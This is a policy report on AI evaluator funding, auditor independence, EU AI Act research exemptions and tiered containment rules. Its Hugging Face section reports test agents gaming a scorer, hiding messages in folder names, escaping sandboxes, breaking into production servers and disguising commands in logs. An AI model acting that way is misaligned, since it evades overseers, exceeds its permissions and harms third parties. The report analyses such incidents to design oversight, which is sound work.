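The UK institute is the best-funded public evaluator. According to the annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT, it has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them (including any tools) and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model did. A small developer can use Inspect instead of writing its own evaluation software, but it still needs good tasks and people who can interpret the results.

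The ministry's October 2025 plans gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, or from about $80 million to $134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

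The United States spends much less. Its main evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A loan of $10 million over two years brought CAISI's budget to about $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it.

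The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A House bill would allow CAISI $20 million, and the draft Great American AI Act would allow $100 million, according to Transformer. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

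NIST is also building tests outside CAISI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models in selected areas on data developers cannot get elsewhere, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help testing for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU also has four testing and experimentation facilities, with combined funding of more than €220 million, where companies try out AI for farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities. These facilities are of little use for testing whether a general-purpose model can help build a weapon. Under the AI Act, member states must also set up regulatory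 sandboxes, in which firms develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Small firms can normally take part for free, but the sandboxes mainly help them bring particular products to market.

Two non-profits fill some of the gaps. METR, a research group in California, tests how well AI agents complete long tasks. It relies on donations and does not charge developers for evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened in January 2026 with $7.5 million. It develops standards for audits of frontier developers but does not conduct them.

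Public computing programmes supply hardware, mostly to researchers, but they do not supply tests. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. An American pilot programme gives researchers time on public and donated machines, and SB 53 created a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute.

None of these programmes guarantees a small frontier developer a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The UK institute and CAISI work mostly with the leading companies, under voluntary agreements. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer releases list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. In effect, British taxpayers paid for expert testing for two of the world's richest AI developers. The public benefits when those companies fix the flaws, but a start-up that has to buy similar help is at a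 disadvantage.

### Five ways to pay

| Method | Who pays | Effect on a small developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The public | No charge | A legislature can cut the budget |
| Flat fee | Every developer pays the same | Heaviest burden relative to its size | The fee can deter entry |
| Pro-rata levy | Developers, in proportion to revenue or another measure | Charge grows with the firm | The evaluator depends on its largest payers |
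| Pooled industry fund | Developers jointly | Depends on how the fund sets contributions | Large members may control the fund |
| Client-paid auditor | Each developer pays the auditor it chooses | Full market price | The auditor has a reason to please its client |

General taxation is the simplest way to fund shared evaluations and the easiest on small firms. The $84 million that IFP recommends for CAISI is about 25 cents per American. Taxpayers also benefit, because the results help governments prepare for attacks that use any developer's model. The main objection is that AI companies create the risk and can easily afford to measure it.

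New York has chosen a levy. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large frontier developers will pay a pro-rata share of the Department of Financial Services' cost of administering their disclosure duties. A developer that doesn't pay faces fines starting at $1,000 a day. The levy excludes smaller frontier developers, but it funds the handling of registrations rather than model testing.

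"Pro rata" means in proportion to some measure, and the choice of measure determines what each firm pays. Suppose three developers with annual revenues of $40 billion, $19 billion and $1 billion must cover a $60 million evaluation programme.

| Revenue | Equal shares | Share of revenue | Levy by revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% | $40 million | 0.1% |
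| $19 billion | $20 million | 0.11% | $19 million | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | $1 million | 0.1% |

If firms split the cost equally, the smallest would pay 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. The revenue levy would remove that difference, saving the smallest firm $19 million a year and costing the largest $20 million more.

A revenue levy would charge nothing to a well-funded start-up that has not begun to sell its model. Legislators may want that, or they may prefer to charge each firm on its revenue or its research spending, whichever is larger. A start-up with no sales and $1.2 billion in research spending would then pay about $1.2 million, or 0.1% of that spending, if it joined the three firms in the example.

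The levy could cover the cost of building tests, and a small charge could cover the computing for each extra run. If testing were free, a developer might ask for repeated tests of every minor version and delay everyone else. A charge of a few hundred dollars a run would not deter a serious start-up.

### Drug-review fees and the audit regulator

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The FDA waives the fee for a company's first application if the company has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved drug on the market.

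An AI regulator could waive the fee for a small developer's first frontier model. Suppose ten developers each owed $6 million towards the same $60 million programme, and two of them qualified for a waiver. The other eight would have to pay $7.5 million each, or taxpayers would have to contribute $12 million. A waiver is easier to administer than a levy, but the developer's fee could jump from nothing to the full amount when it submits its second model. A waiver also covers only the evaluator's fee. The developer would still have to secure its model and prepare documents for the evaluator, just as a small drug company with a fee waiver still has to pay for its clinical trials.

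In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would review drugs. The median time to approve a standard new drug application fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. But deadlines can encourage hasty decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis.

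The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies, is a closer model for a levy. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, most of it paid by public companies in proportion to their market value. The smallest companies, generally those worth less than $75 million, pay nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the budget and the levy every year, which limits what the board can charge. Market value would be harder to use for AI developers, because many are private and investors value them only when they raise money.

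The board's levy pays only for checking auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as Illinois will require large frontier developers to do. A similar levy for AI could pay a public body to inspect private evaluators, which would cost much less than testing every model. But small developers would still pay the full cost of their own audits.

### Who chooses the auditor

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, publishing it costs the evaluator $5 million in expected income. Barring developers from tying payment to the result does not remove this pressure, because the evaluator can still lose future contracts. The pressure is especially strong in frontier AI, which has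 so few clients that losing one could put an evaluator out of business.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings just below the limit.

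The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a different system with four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a pollution limit. Their more honest reports also led plants to cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

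Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment and central payment would achieve alone. The repeated measurements may have been essential, since without them nobody could have identified a dishonest auditor. Similar checks would be easier for some parts of an AI evaluation than for others. A second team can rerun a cyber test and compare the scores, but it cannot as easily check a judgement that a company's safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

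Anthropic has proposed several of the same reforms. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would certify their independence, which could include disclosing their funding, shareholdings and board seats. Governments could also license evaluators and require their staff to wait before taking jobs with developers. They could pay for evaluations themselves or arrange a common industry fund to do so.

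Under the proposal, the evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the developer and publish its own review. It would state whether it disagreed with any of the key claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would generally be free to publish its criticisms as long as it protected confidential information. Publication would help outsiders recognise a weak review, but well-written reasoning can rest on poor tests. The experience in Gujarat suggests that a regulator should also repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests and use the results in its ratings.

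Random assignment will be harder with so few firms. If only four evaluators are qualified and two have recently worked for a developer, only two remain in the draw. Anthropic would therefore support new evaluators with money and other resources. Its funding proposals could also help small developers, because a common fund with contributions based on revenue would spare them most of the price of an audit. A fund that charged every member equally would have the same effect as a flat fee.

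Government could instead run the evaluations itself. In the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis, Khan argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. The government already has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. It would still need access to the models, up-to-date methods, skilled staff and arrangements for sharing classified information between agencies. Anthropic also accepts that a government evaluator might eventually replace private ones.

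Other proposals would leave testing to private organisations and make government responsible for its quality. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee the organisations that audit developers, according to Transformer. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

### Capture of the shared body

Funding evaluations through a common body instead of individual contracts changes the risk of capture but does not remove it. In the levy example, the largest developer pays two-thirds of the budget. If it could withhold its contribution or threaten to leave the scheme, the evaluator might hesitate to criticise it. Legislators can reduce this risk by making payment compulsory, fixing the budget for several years and giving contributors no say over tests or appointments. A reserve fund would also help, because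 the largest developer's revenue could fall sharply.

Gifts in kind can create the same dependence. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The conflict of interest is limited because the lab will detect biological threats, not evaluate those companies' models. The conflict would be serious if a regulator relied on the companies it oversees for two-thirds of its resources. Evaluators need access to the models they test, but the law could require developers to provide it rather than leave it voluntary.

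Large developers can gain influence through their technical knowledge even when their money gives them none. Khan warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. A small developer may have no one to send to a working group on cyber tests. The evaluator could pay for small firms and outside researchers to take part, and publish draft methods for comment before adopting them.

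Public funding protects an evaluator from pressure by developers but leaves it exposed to political pressure. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A House bill would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline CAISI. A guaranteed levy would give CAISI more financial independence, though a president could still dismiss its head unless the law prevented this.

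### Queues

Zero Energy took much less time to run than to build. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Queues are more likely to form because of a shortage of specialists to prepare tests and interpret results than a shortage of computing. A regulator can rent more computing within hours but may take a year to hire and clear an expert in biological weapons.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose developers submit three models a month and the evaluator can finish two. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and a newly submitted model will wait six months. That wait would cost the start-up in the earlier licensing example $60 million, three times what the smallest firm in the levy example would pay even if the levy were split equally. For small developers, the size of the evaluator's budget may therefore matter more than how the government raises it.

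Large developers have an advantage in a queue even if officials handle models strictly in order. They can submit early versions, keep earning money from existing products and assign staff to answer questions immediately. A public evaluator could reserve some capacity for firms submitting their first model. It could also use a short screening test to clear models that are well below the level of concern, which would free specialists for the rest. If it missed its deadline, it could pay a licensed private evaluator to do the work, so that a shortage of officials would not lead to a long wait or an untested release.

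Selling faster reviews would raise money and shorten the wait for developers who paid. But unless the money expanded total review capacity, other developers, mostly smaller firms, would wait longer.

### Secrecy and reliance on one set of tests

A shared evaluator has to keep its test questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train models to do well or badly on them. It can still publish its software and general method, as the UK institute does with Inspect. Small developers could practise on tests the evaluator has retired. This would help them more than large firms, which can hire former evaluators who know how the tests work.

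Such secrecy has failed badly in accounting. Staff who left the oversight board for the audit firm KPMG gave it confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that it had used the information to revise its earlier work and had cheated on training exams. This supports Anthropic's suggestion of a waiting period before evaluators' staff can join a developer.

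The shared body would also hold every competitor's secrets, possibly including models without safeguards, so a thief who broke in could steal from all of them at once. Anthropic wants evaluators' security to be proportionate to their access and to the harm a theft could cause. Meeting that standard adds a fixed cost, which several evaluators could share by using a common secure facility. Developers could also keep the model on their own computers and let the evaluator connect to it, but the evaluator would then have to confirm that it was testing the right model.

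Sharing one set of tests saves money, but any mistake in them affects every developer who uses them. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second team designs its own test with the same error rate, and the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the ability only 4% of the time. If both teams use the same tasks and tools, the joint miss rate could stay near 20%.

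Two recent evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show why regulators benefit from more than one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In the UK institute's tests, the model broke into a hardened network in every run that finished. Both results may be right, because "hardened" can describe very different defences. Nobody was actively defending the UK network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Irregular also tested the ability to avoid detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A regulator might overestimate what the model could do against an alert defender if it had only the UK result, or conclude that well-protected companies were safe if it had only Irregular's.

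A shared programme could set aside part of its budget for a second team that designs tests independently. In the levy example, 10% of the budget would provide $6 million a year and cost the smallest developer $100,000. The second team could concentrate on models that score close to a legal threshold, where an error in the first test is most likely to change a developer's duties, and on a few models chosen at random.

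## Which research can safely be exempt

Even a well-funded evaluator could not examine every experiment on an AI model, and most are too harmless to justify the effort. Exempting harmless experiments also helps competition, because universities and young firms often experiment for years before they earn anything, and later entrants build on what they publish. But an exemption can cover dangerous work. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

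### Four ways to define exempt research

| Research is exempt if | Dangerous work this lets through | Harmless or useful work it still burdens |
|---|---|---|
| A university or small firm does it | A campus team with a dangerous model; a risky project moved to a start-up | Independent researchers, non-profit testers, safety teams at large firms |
| It happens before release | Internal tests and internal use of the strongest models | A paper published together with its model; studies of models already on sale |
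| The developer releases the model openly | The irreversible release of a dangerous model | A team that shares its model only with vetted researchers |
| Its risk is low | Abilities that the tests missed | Defensive work on dangerous models, such as building better tests |

An exemption based on who does the research is easy to administer, since an official can check a university's accreditation in minutes. New York's exemption for academic research works this way. Such an exemption is fairly safe while only companies can afford to train frontier models, but a university can already download a strong open-weight model and fine-tune it cheaply. Europe also gives relief based on company size. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, is meant to extend some measures for small firms to companies that have just outgrown that status.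 This makes growth less costly, but like the American revenue exemptions, it is unrelated to how dangerous a firm's model is.

Exempting work before release rests on the assumption that a product cannot hurt the public until someone supplies it. That assumption holds for a car that is still being designed, but it is less true of an AI agent with network access.

Open release lets outsiders study a model and lets small firms build on it, which is a good reason to reduce an open developer's paperwork. Open developers should still run safety tests, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

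A risk-based exemption best fits the purpose of the rules, but a developer may have to test a model to learn whether it is exempt. The exemption can also burden people working on defences, who often need the most dangerous models.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act exempts a model or system if its developer built it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets this narrowly, so a model built for both science and sale would not qualify. The Act also covers a general-purpose system that a scientist merely uses for research, according to recital 25 in its preamble.

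The Act does not define "scientific". Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Improving a production process counts as product research instead. By that analogy, a small, contained experiment would qualify, but a company's programme to build its next commercial model probably would not. Other scholars compare the Act with EU privacy law, which counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. A court that preferred this comparison could exempt much more corporate research.

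A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts a system into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its reach depends heavily on the meaning of "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union. Pistillo argues that a company puts an unreleased system into service when it gives the system to its staff to work with, and that a general-purpose model inside the system then counts as being on the market. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

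Two passages in the Act count against this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo replies that a broad exclusion would perversely cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones.

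The pre-market exemption can also end too early for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post models or code on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. But the duties for general-purpose models will not apply to many of them. A model trained specifically to simulate weather is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, according to the Commission's examples in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*.

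Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that open-source developers get only partial relief. They can skip the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They get no relief if the model poses systemic risk. This division is sensible because publishing a model can replace some of the paperwork but can't replace safety testing.

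### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

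The agents found one another through a shared store of software packages, where they left messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than stealing the answers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used an unknown flaw in the package store to reach the internet. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, 11 days after the first agents reached the internet.

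This test would have met many definitions of exempt research because it took place inside a company, before release and for a safety purpose. Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the internal prototype.

The danger came from what the agents could do, how many of them there were and how weakly OpenAI had contained them. There were warnings as early as May, when agents first left notes for one another and some reached the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July after blocking the flaws it knew about, but agents found another way out the next day.

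The METR account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could redact confidential information. Their remit did not include judging how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so they explain what the agents did better than why the controls failed. An experiment with tens of thousands of agents also does not show that a university running ten poses a similar risk.

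Anthropic and Google have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

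### Whether the exemption covers escaped agents

European officials had no advance notice of the Hugging Face break-in. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," said Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, according to The Next Web. The EU's AI Office later decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

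The Commission has given three reasons why the Act might apply, and they have different consequences:

- It told Soares that developers of advanced models must reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. This would cover every large internal test.
- It told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model "might" count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.
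- An unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, rejects the Commission's case. He argues that the Act plainly excludes development and testing, and that an agent escaping is not the same as a company putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus, partly because the Act is a product law that focuses on when a product reaches the market. The rule on real-world testing does not resolve the problem, because it covers tests that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory.

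Scannell's reading best fits the wording of the pre-market exemption if OpenAI staff were not yet using the prototype for ordinary work. If they were, Pistillo's argument is much stronger. The exemption is also harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in late June.

The unnamed official's position works least well as a rule for future research. Two laboratories could run the same test with the same poor containment, and the Act would apply only to the one whose agents got out. A developer needs to know its duties before the test begins. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents one by one does not give legal certainty. He wants the law updated if the exemption proves to be that broad. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies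 as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

### How nuclear, biological and drug rules treat research

American nuclear law has lighter rules for research reactors but still requires a licence. Section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act limits the regulator to the minimum regulation needed for safety and security, so that "widespread and diverse" research can go on. The largest of these reactors, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, produces 20 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a typical power reactor.

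Larger research reactors and those with riskier designs face stricter requirements. Under the regulator's long-standing rules, a research reactor becomes a "testing facility" above 10 megawatts, or above 1 megawatt if it has certain features, such as liquid fuel. It must then go through a public hearing and review by an independent committee of experts. The law also lets an operator recover at most 75% of its annual costs by selling energy and services other than research and education, which makes it hard to run a power business under a research licence. Even small reactors can have accidents. A fuel element overheated at the institute's reactor in 2021, and the reactor stayed shut for about two years.

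The National Institutes of Health (NIH) use a finer scale for experiments that combine or synthesise genetic material. Under the 2024 version of the NIH Guidelines, many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* are exempt unless the culture exceeds 10 litres or the DNA comes from especially dangerous microbes. For some low-risk, non-exempt experiments, the scientist notifies the institution's biosafety committee when work starts. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first, and a few, such as cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, also need NIH approval.

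Local committees keep most decisions quick and cheap. The NIH began with strict rules in 1976 and exempted whole classes of experiment two years later, as scientists learned more about the risks. But the Guidelines bind institutions only as a condition of NIH funding, so a company without that funding can ignore them. An AI rule that covered only publicly funded institutions would miss most frontier research.

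Drug trials begin with an exemption too. American law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug between states, and an investigational new drug application lifts that bar for research. The sponsor submits animal data, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The first trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and later ones are larger. The sponsor has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that may be due to the drug, and it may not market the drug as safe or effective. If nobody enrols for two years, the FDA can make the application inactive.

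A scientist studying a drug already on the market can often skip the application if the study does not significantly increase the risk and is not meant to support a new use or new advertising. An ethics committee still reviews it. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that anyone can already download.

None of these regimes treats research as safe in itself. Their limits on quantity work well because litres and megawatts are easy to measure and closely related to the harm. AI has no equally good unit, and an AI system, unlike a reactor, may search for ways around its own controls. An AI exemption therefore needs capability tests as well as limits on scale, and someone has to try to break the containment before anyone relies on it.

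### A tiered exemption

These precedents suggest a three-tier exemption. A capability filter, such as a compute threshold plus a cheap screening test, would separate the first tier from the second. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Free | Notification with containment | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The model is below the filter | The model is above the filter, and tests have not shown a listed danger | Tests show a listed danger |
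| Security | Ordinary precautions | Sandbox with no open internet access; logs the agents cannot change; a named person who can stop the run | The same, plus an outside team that tries to break the containment |
| Scale | No limit | Up to 100 agents at once without further review | Set in the licence |
| Release | Allowed | After full tests | Only under the rules for releasing dangerous models |
| Expiry | When the model gains major new abilities | After 12 months, a major change or an escape | After 12 months or at the end of the project |

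Legislators or a regulator would publish the list of dangers. The list might include expert-level help with a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended networks unaided, and escaping from a secure test environment. In a country that rejects licensing, an outside audit of the containment could replace the licence.

A developer in the middle tier would file a short notice describing what the model can do, which tools its agents will have and where the developer keeps the weights. The developer could start work the same day, as some biologists can under the NIH Guidelines, but the regulator could put the work on hold if the plan looked unsafe. This tier would also have to cover capability tests, because a developer does not know what a new model can do before testing it.

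If a test revealed a listed danger, the developer would apply for a licence and could continue contained work at the existing scale while it waited. The regulator would have 30 days to decide or impose a hold. This would spare a small firm from paying idle staff during a long review, but it would be safe only if the regulator had enough staff to read the applications.

The limit on agents exists because the risk of an escape grows with the number of runs. Suppose each agent run has a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious escape. With 100 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 0.1%, but with 30,000 runs it is 26%. This assumes the runs are independent. The agents at OpenAI helped one another, so the true risk may grow faster.

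Logs need special protection for a similar reason. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made some commands look like other commands. These cases were small tests, but a regulator should not rely on records that agents can alter.

Containment may fail despite these precautions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A serious escape should therefore suspend the exemption immediately, until someone outside the project has checked the repair. The developer should have to notify the regulator and any victim within a fixed period. It should also have to monitor its tests closely enough to discover escapes quickly, because a 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery is of little use if discovery takes 11 days.

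Expiry dates stop companies from calling a product "research" indefinitely. They also let the regulator move work down a tier as evidence accumulates, as the NIH did.

### Three cases

A university team might download an open-weight model to study why it gives false answers. The team would have no duties if the model is below the filter and would file a notice if it is above. Even above the filter, rules on guarding the original weights would be pointless because anyone can download them. A listed danger should not require a full licence either when the study adds no significant risk, by analogy with research on marketed drugs.

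That would change if the team gave hacking tools to hundreds of agents, or planned to publish a version of the model that it had made better at designing pathogens. The team would then need containment or a licence for the added risk, even if it were academic. It could not easily claim the EU Act's scientific exemption for the model, because the model's developer built it for general use. Pistillo notes that a system specially built around such a model might still qualify, because the Act refers to "AI systems or AI models".

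A start-up that distils a strong model might use only 10^24 FLOP in training, so a compute threshold alone would leave it free. The screening test would show whether the small model had inherited enough ability to need closer study. If so, the start-up would file a notice and run the full tests, perhaps at a public facility. It could release the model if those tests found no listed danger, but would otherwise need a licence to continue. In the EU, the start-up could do its early work under the pre-market exemption, which would end when it offered the model to customers. It should not be able to extend the exemption by calling thousands of paying customers "beta testers".

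A conventional research exemption handles the large laboratory's internal model worst. A prototype like OpenAI's would be far above the filter, and a run of tens of thousands of agents would exceed the notification tier's limit on scale. The laboratory would need outside review before the run and a licence once tests showed advanced hacking ability. The escapes in May would have suspended the exemption if OpenAI had recognised and reported them.

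It is unclear whether this would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believed its sandboxes isolated the agents, and an inspector who only read the plan might have agreed. An outside team that attacked the package store would have had a better chance of finding the problem. California already requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but that duty does not include outside testing of the containment.

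In these cases, the organisation best able to pay bears the heaviest duties. Those duties depend on its model and the scale of its tests rather than its revenue, so a small laboratory running the same experiment would have the same duties.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Independent researchers find flaws that developers miss, but looking for them can be legally risky. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and the developer can close a tester's account. Testers may also face claims under computer misuse or copyright law. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules.

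Existing legal protection for researchers is incomplete. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or private companies. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on AI bias and similar flaws. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change.

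Some tests also produce illegal material. The amended EU Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council state in a recital that the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. A tester working in several countries would still have to check each country's law.

A statutory safe harbour could protect testers from lawsuits, prosecution and account closure. To qualify, they would have to use their own accounts or systems they had permission to test, stop once they had shown that a flaw existed, and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to report the flaw privately and give the developer a fixed time, such as 90 days, to repair it before publishing. They could not use the model's answers to train a competing model, because a rival could otherwise distil it under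 the label of safety research. The safe harbour would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the company had not agreed to be a target.

Protection from punishment does not give testers access to unreleased models. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware while drafting that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator could make access for outside investigators a condition of the notification and licence tiers, so that investigations would not depend on a developer's goodwill.

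## What competition authorities should do in an AI licensing regime

Thresholds, shared tests and research exemptions can make safety rules cheaper for small developers to follow, but they do not make anyone responsible for checking whether the rules as a whole shut out competitors. A licensing body has little incentive to check, because the public will blame it for a dangerous release, but hardly anyone will notice a start-up that never entered the market. Competition authorities, such as the US Justice Department's antitrust division and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), already make such checks in other industries. How much authority they should have over AI rules depends partly on how dangerous market power is in itself.

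### The competition-first case

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States never wrote proper rules for the markets AI developers depend on. Developers take training data from the web, social media and data brokers, run their models on cloud services, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Large technology companies control much of this. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws covering only a few frontier developers may be necessary now, but such laws would leave that control in place. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data.

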